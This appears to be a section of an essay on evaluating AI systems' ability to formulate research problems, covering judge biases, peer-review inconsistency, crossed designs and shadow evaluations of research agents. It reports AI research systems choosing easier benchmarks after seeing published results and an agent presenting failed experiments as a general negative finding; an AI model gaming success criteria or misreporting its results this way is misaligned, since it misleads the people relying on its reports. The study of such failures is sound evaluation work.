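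Developers can more easily claim success by reporting only their best results. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Disclosing every submission would solve this problem and take little effort, but the developer has to agree to it.

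### Order, length and a judge's own style

A judge that always prefers the first of two proposals will answer a repeated question the same way every time, but it will be right only about half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges and found that highly consistent judges often had a severe bias of this kind.

The usual defence, as in *TASTE*, is to average each judge's answers over both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. This cancels a constant preference for whichever option comes first, but it can't make a judge's answers useful if they depended only on position.

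According to *Reliability without Validity*, studies from 2023 also found that judges strongly favoured longer answers, but all 21 of the newer judges showed very little of this bias. Evaluations of research may still be an exception, since *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT may give higher scores to longer or more linguistically complex abstracts.

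Some judges also favour proposals from models in their own family, perhaps because they find the style familiar. *IdeaScientist* (2026) found that this preference was negligible for Qwen3.6-27B and larger for Claude-4.8, so it used Qwen as its main judge. The study didn't find that this choice reduced accuracy much. Claude agreed with the other judges slightly more often than Qwen did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

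*IdeaScientist* also reports more favourable evidence on model judges. Two human experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The scores of the best three model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, and the paper concludes that such judges are a reasonable substitute for experts.

This comparison slightly favors the models. The average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's scores, so a third expert as reliable as the other two should correlate with that average at about 0.63. The models' correlations are slightly lower, but with only 50 proposals the difference could be due to chance.

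Even a judge that agrees with experts on ordinary proposals could be easy to game, because that agreement may not hold after a system trains on the judge's scores. Using separate judges for testing, like the three that Tong and colleagues used, avoids evaluating a system with the same judge it was trained on, but the test judges may favor the same style as the training judge.

### When a second committee reads the same papers

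Human experts are also inconsistent. At NeurIPS 2014, two independent committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers and rejected about half of those the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers at NeurIPS 2021 (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with an expected 35% if both had accepted the same share at random. Again, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

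The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one match. Reviewers may reliably reject poor work but still disagree about what is outstanding, which is a problem for anyone choosing the single best formulation from a large set. The organisers also considered whether the papers would interest a broader audience, so the choices weren't based purely on quality.

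The earlier estimate that half of a reviewer's score reflects shared opinion may be too high. If it were right, the average scores of two committees with three reviewers each should correlate at about 0.75, but in 2014 the correlation was 0.55.

Shared opinion can also be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain. The committees would agree, but for a bad reason, and their shared mistake would look like quality in the statistical estimate.

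One common defence is to let reviewers discuss their disagreements. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose from 0.575 before author replies and reviewer discussion to 0.586 afterwards. That is a small gain in consistency for a lot of work, though the discussions may have caught individual errors or improved the papers. In *TASTE*, discussion improved agreement only among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about.

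Discussion can also make reviewers' errors less independent. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in which 369 evaluators scored research projects and saw other evaluators' scores. According to Roberto's *Negativity Bias* (2022), they concluded that negative information had more influence than positive information, so sharing opinions could make funding more conservative. A panel can reduce this risk by recording everyone's independent scores before the discussion and keeping them afterwards.

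### How grant reviewers treat novelty

Many of the model judges were too willing to see novelty, but human reviewers may penalise it. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with a US medical school that was offering grants for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, without knowing who had written them.

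A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell sharply for the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate put the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel on a 10-point scale, after adjusting for features such as length and the author's publication record.

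This doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased. The researchers couldn't vary novelty at random, and they acknowledge that highly novel projects may really have worse prospects. An unusual pair of keywords could indicate either a breakthrough or an idea that others had good reason not to try.

Reviewers were assigned at random, so the study gives stronger evidence about expertise. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest from it. The researchers think experts may notice more flaws. A proposal's rank could therefore depend on whether specialists or outsiders reviewed it.

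Adding more reviewers won't remove a penalty for novelty if most of them apply it. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) explain in *Choose Your Moments* that averaging scores can put novel ideas at a further disadvantage. These ideas are less likely to receive consistently high scores, so an agency that funds the highest averages will tend to pass over projects that some reviewers love and others dislike. The agency could reserve some grants for such projects, but it would then also fund more ideas that deserved their low scores.

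Combining human and model judges would not necessarily balance their biases. The models seem to give higher scores to proposals that look novel, while the human reviewers gave low scores to proposals with unusual content. A familiar idea described in new terminology could therefore score well with both.

### Waiting to see what happened

Later outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on how promising a proposal looked. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores of 414 accepted papers with their citation counts. The correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among rejected papers they could trace to later publication, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

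Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, which makes a correlation harder to detect. But grant reviews show a similar pattern. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that the scores were informative mainly for the top 2% of applications. Between there and the top 20%, the usual cutoff for funding, they were almost no help in predicting later success.

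Judging formulations by their later outcomes protects against fluent wording and a judge's liking for its own style, because neither makes a solution work. But outcomes can take years, and a test may be out of date by then. They also depend on money, skill and luck, and rejected projects often have no outcomes to measure. A tester who can't wait can pay someone to carry out a few of the proposals and have judges score the results. These scores can be lower than the ones the proposals received on paper.

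## Carrying out the formulation and judging the result

Suppose the tomato laboratory funds the project on getting farmers to photograph their plants earlier, then counts the plants saved. If the count is disappointing, the question may have been a poor one, or the team may have carried out the project badly.

### Giving every problem to every solver

A tester can separate these explanations by having several systems formulate problems and then giving every system's problems to every solver. Statisticians call this a crossed design.

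Take the two invented systems that swapped places earlier. System A formulates 20% of vague problems adequately and solves 90% of those. System B formulates 50% adequately but solves only 60% of those. A tester who doesn't know these rates asks both systems to formulate a problem for each of many vague situations, then gives all the problems to both systems to solve. If each system solves the other's adequate problems as often as its own, the success rates should be close to these:

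| | A solves | B solves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's problems | 18% | 12% | 15% |
| B's problems | 45% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Average | 31.5% | 21% | |

The formulation effect is the difference between the row averages, 37.5 − 15 = 22.5 points in B's favour. The solving effect is the difference between the column averages, 31.5 − 21 = 10.5 points in A's favour. If each system had worked only on its own problems, the tester would have seen 18% for A and 30% for B. B's lead of 12 points is its advantage in formulating minus its disadvantage in solving, and the tester couldn't have separated the two. The full table also shows that the best results come when B formulates the problems and A solves them.

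These effects are averages. B's problems raise the success rate by 27 points when A solves them but by only 18 when B does, because a good problem helps a good solver more. In both cases, the success rate rises by a factor of 2.5.

However, the table isn't enough to determine the original rates. A's 18% could come from formulating 20% of problems adequately and solving 90% of them, or from formulating 30% adequately and solving 60%. To find out which, someone would have to inspect the formulations as well as the results.

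The tester also needs a rule for when a solver may change the question. A solver who receives a bad question may replace it with a better one, as Kimball's statistician eventually did, and the formulator would then get credit for the solver's work. Forbidding every change would prevent this, but it would also stop solvers from fixing small mistakes that any competent person would fix.

### Forty-three ideas, before and after

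Two linked studies from Stanford University evaluated research ideas first as written proposals and then after other people had carried them out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers who study language technology to write one idea each. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, such as reducing bias in language models. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting a model, so they were cheap to test. A language model rewrote every idea in the same style, and 79 experts then wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from people.

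The experts gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty but only 0.10 with feasibility, so they had little to do with whether the experts thought anyone could carry out the idea.

The writers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with a new idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system, by contrast, generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a ranking program picked the most promising.

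The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers chose their preferred topics and then received a random idea within them. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper on it. Then 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

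| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four measures and finished behind on all four. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. There is clearer evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, and their scores on the other three measures also fell significantly more.

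Worse execution probably doesn't explain this. Reviewers thought both groups of projects followed the original ideas about equally closely, and they gave the code the same average score. The researchers did spend less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113), which may have had some effect. In six AI projects, they replaced a proposed human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but leaving these projects out didn't change the conclusions.

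The reviews suggest a better explanation. When reviewers had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Once they had results, nearly all of them took the results into account. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which they had mostly overlooked in the proposals.

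Selection may have contributed too. The ranking program had already selected the AI ideas for how good they looked on paper, while the human ideas went through no such selection. If some of the same superficial features raised both an idea's rank and its reviewer scores, the AI ideas' scores would tend to fall more once there were real results. The same thing happened to the best-scored of the 80 proposals, which was only half as far above average as its score suggested.

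Only one researcher carried out each idea. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it can't show whether a particular project failed because of the idea or the researcher. The topics were also fixed in advance, so the studies tested how a project was framed within a topic, not how the topic was chosen.

Both studies are now dated as evidence about AI, since the model behind the ideas dates from June 2024. Some later work compares the ideas themselves instead of their results. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) examines whether the overall spread of AI ideas resembles that of the ideas in published papers. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 37,802 ideas from four AI research systems. In that analysis, the AI ideas stayed closer to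 their source papers than human research did and mostly recombined existing methods. Neither comparison can replace carrying out the ideas, because a method that recombines two old ones may still work very well.

### Six days with someone else's question

Researchers have tested newer models with a different method, the shadow evaluation. An AI agent works on the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

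Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. One was about whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was about an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old. Each agent was based on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credits, a separate allowance for processors, and internet access.

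The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable draft. But the authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, which both graders said resembled the graders' own early approaches. But the agents misjudged when they had tested a direction enough. The one working on personality planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The one working on the alarm tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. Instead of trying a new approach in the more than 100 hours it had left, it argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings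 could beat ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the argument a kind of "proof by example".

A small test that fails to find an improvement is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose a new alarm catches 60% of failures and the old one catches 50%. If a researcher tries each alarm on 50 failures, a standard statistical test will detect the improvement only about 17% of the time. A researcher who initially gave the new alarm a 50% chance of being this much better and a 50% chance of being no better should still give it a 46% chance of being better after a negative result. With 500 failures for each alarm, the test would detect the improvement about 89% of the time, and a negative result would lower that chance to 10%. The researcher would have good reason to give up after a negative result from the larger test, but not from the smaller one.

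The agents could have run larger tests, since both finished with more than half of their model credits unused. Most of the automated reviews they received were also negative, but both agents gave too much weight to a lenient outside tool that recommended accepting some early drafts.

### What the supplied question leaves to the agent

People supplied the main questions, so these experiments can't show whether the agents would have chosen good ones. They test whether an agent can decide what evidence would answer a question and when to reformulate it.

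Part of the definition of success also came with the questions. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes in the data, and the method had to depend on something specific to this type of model. The agent still had to choose datasets and comparisons that would show whether an alarm met these requirements, and Nguyen criticised its choice of both.

The supplied question can also leave out the reason for asking it. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, wrote in a side comment that the paper missed the point of the original. He and his co-authors wanted a map of personality traits that people could search when training future models. The agent's instructions asked for a way to measure and control traits but didn't mention this use. Africa said he wouldn't put the comment in a real review, and it would be unfair to mark the agent down for failing to guess the purpose. But a person who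 joined the project could have asked what the map was for.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's software for agents. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Unlike the first agent, which had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts, it found and used a real dataset with the kind of shift the alarm was meant to detect. But it didn't make a novel contribution either. Kirgis and colleagues report no grade from the original authors for this run, so the comparison between the two agents depends on the testers' own judgment.

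The graders of the first two runs knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. The testers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews so that others could check them. The specific complaints about tiny datasets and unsupported conclusions would be serious no matter who wrote the papers.

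The small sample is a bigger problem. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections are no reason to think the estimate was too high. The agents' mistakes, recorded in the logs, are more informative than the rejections because the same ones appeared in all three runs.

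The design may have encouraged one of these mistakes. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, so an agent whose approaches had all failed had a reason to present the failure as a discovery. A tester could remove this incentive by accepting a short report on what the agent tried and why it stopped.

More capable models may also do better. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 made the same kinds of mistakes but reviewed the literature less thoroughly and wrote much worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

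They describe shadow evaluations as a kind of open-world evaluation, in which an agent works on a long, realistic task and people interpret what it did. In an earlier open-world evaluation, an agent with a similar set-up built and released an iPhone app by itself. It is fairly easy to tell whether an app has been released, but much harder to tell whether six failed approaches have settled a research question.

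### Published studies and human-led projects

At about the same time, in *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in the natural sciences. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, specialised AI systems wrote full research papers, and experts who weren't the original authors compared them with a published original. Using published work makes test cases much easier to find, but an AI system might find the original paper or have learned about it in training.

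A paper by Gulluoglu and colleagues, which shares an author with that study, appears to summarise the same work. None of the five AI systems matched the scope or depth of the original papers. The same system also gave different results when it ran again, which is another reason to run each project more than once.

In their own study, they tried three scientific problems twice, first with AI systems working alone and then with people leading and AI assisting. One problem was to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases won't respond to treatment. An AI system called Kosmos worked for about eight hours and produced a convincing report, but it missed two important datasets and treated two nearly identical ones as independent.

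The researchers then assembled the data themselves and gave the AI systems the finished table. This resembles the earlier suggestion of supplying an expert's answer at one stage to see whether the rest improves. On AUROC, the measure used in the churn task, guessing scores 50%. Kosmos averaged 51% on patients from studies it hadn't trained on, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 45%. The human-led models reached 61% to 63%. Collecting the data was therefore not the systems' only difficulty. Gulluoglu and colleagues suspect that the systems tried too few kinds of model.

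This isn't a clean comparison between people and AI, because the people had AI help and started only after seeing how the AI systems had failed. Even so, one AI system matched the human expert on another of the three problems, predicting the properties of possible drugs. That problem came with both the data and the properties to predict, so it left the least to formulate.

### Withholding the question

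A shadow evaluation could also test the choice of question if it gave the agent only the situation. In the alarm example, the agent would receive the models, the earlier literature and a broad purpose, such as making the models safer to use in hospitals, and would then decide what to study.

This test would treat the original authors' question as a competing entry, not as the correct answer. The same solvers would work on both questions, and judges who didn't know where each had come from would assess how far the results served the purpose. The original authors couldn't judge, since they would recognise their own question. Each formulator would also write down beforehand what would count as success and what result would be a reason to stop.

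The AI system in *Closing the Empirical Loop* had some of this freedom. It chose its own questions within a fixed set of psychological tasks and ran studies with human participants. It also had to record its hypotheses before it received the data, which makes it harder for a system to redefine success afterwards. In a study on visual memory, two of its five hypotheses received partial support and the other three received none. But a failed prediction doesn't show that the question was bad, since surprising results can be the most useful.

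The judges also shouldn't rely on a success criterion the system chose for itself. *The more you automate, the less you see* reports experiments in which AI research systems selected the benchmarks for testing their own methods. One system, The AI Scientist v2, chose about equally often from five levels of difficulty when it hadn't seen the best published results, but favoured the easier benchmarks when it had. Another, Agent Laboratory, made more than 80% of its choices from the first four benchmarks on the list, regardless of difficulty. In either case, a good score could reflect the choice of benchmark more than the quality of the research.

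A full version of this test would be expensive. Using 20 situations, two formulators and two solvers would require 80 projects. If each used $3,000 of model credits, as the shadow evaluations allowed, the total would be $240,000 before paying for processors and judges. Si and colleagues paid people $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for a 103-hour project, but they had limited the ideas to ones that a researcher could test within three months, and the researchers could keep the projects and publish them. Hiring experienced people to pursue a question like the alarm for several months would cost far more.

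Twenty situations might also be too few. With the success rates in the invented table, the margin of error would be about 24 points for the formulation effect and 11 for the solving effect, so neither effect would clearly differ from zero. The formulation effect is harder to measure because both solvers work on the same 20 questions from each system, so a few unusually good questions would raise both scores. With 80 situations, the margins would fall to about 12 and 6 points, but the model credits would cost $960,000.

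Using a single AI agent to carry out every project would halve the number of projects and remove differences between solvers. This is becoming more practical because agents can now do much of the engineering. But an agent that gives up after a small test would return a negative result for good and bad questions alike, so the evaluation would show no difference between good and bad formulators.

### Late results and lucky ones

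Judging by outcomes also takes time. The results of the execution study appeared in June 2025, a year after the release of the model that produced the ideas. A developer who waits that long may learn how well an old model formulated problems when they need to decide whether to trust a new one.

Even then, the outcome was reviewers' scores for a short paper, and peer review is inconsistent. Nobody yet knew whether other researchers would use the methods. The tomato laboratory would also have to wait a full growing season to count the plants saved, and longer to learn whether farmers kept using the tool.

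Luck can also make a good choice look bad. In the earlier example, a safe tomato project had a 90% chance of saving 10 plants, and an ambitious one had a 30% chance of saving 200. The ambitious project would save more plants on average, but if the laboratory carries out each project once and credits whichever saves more, it will credit the safe one 63% of the time, which is how often the safe project succeeds and the ambitious one fails.

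Carrying out several projects from each formulator makes the comparison much more reliable. Suppose one formulator always proposes projects like the safe one, another always proposes projects like the ambitious one, and the laboratory carries out ten from each. The ten safe projects can save at most 100 plants in total, while a single success among the ambitious ones saves 200. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one such success is about 97%, so the laboratory will nearly always identify the better formulator. But if all ten ambitious projects depend on the same untested technique, they may all fail together, and the laboratory will have learned little more than it would from one.

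A laboratory that can't afford to carry out every proposal should choose some of them at random. If it funds only the ten with the highest scores, those scores will be so similar that they may not predict the results even when the judge is good. It will also never find out what the low-scored proposals would have achieved. Ten proposals drawn at random from all 80 would give a fairer, though still rough, check on the judge. Some of them will look like a waste of money, but the laboratory has to carry them out as carefully as the rest.
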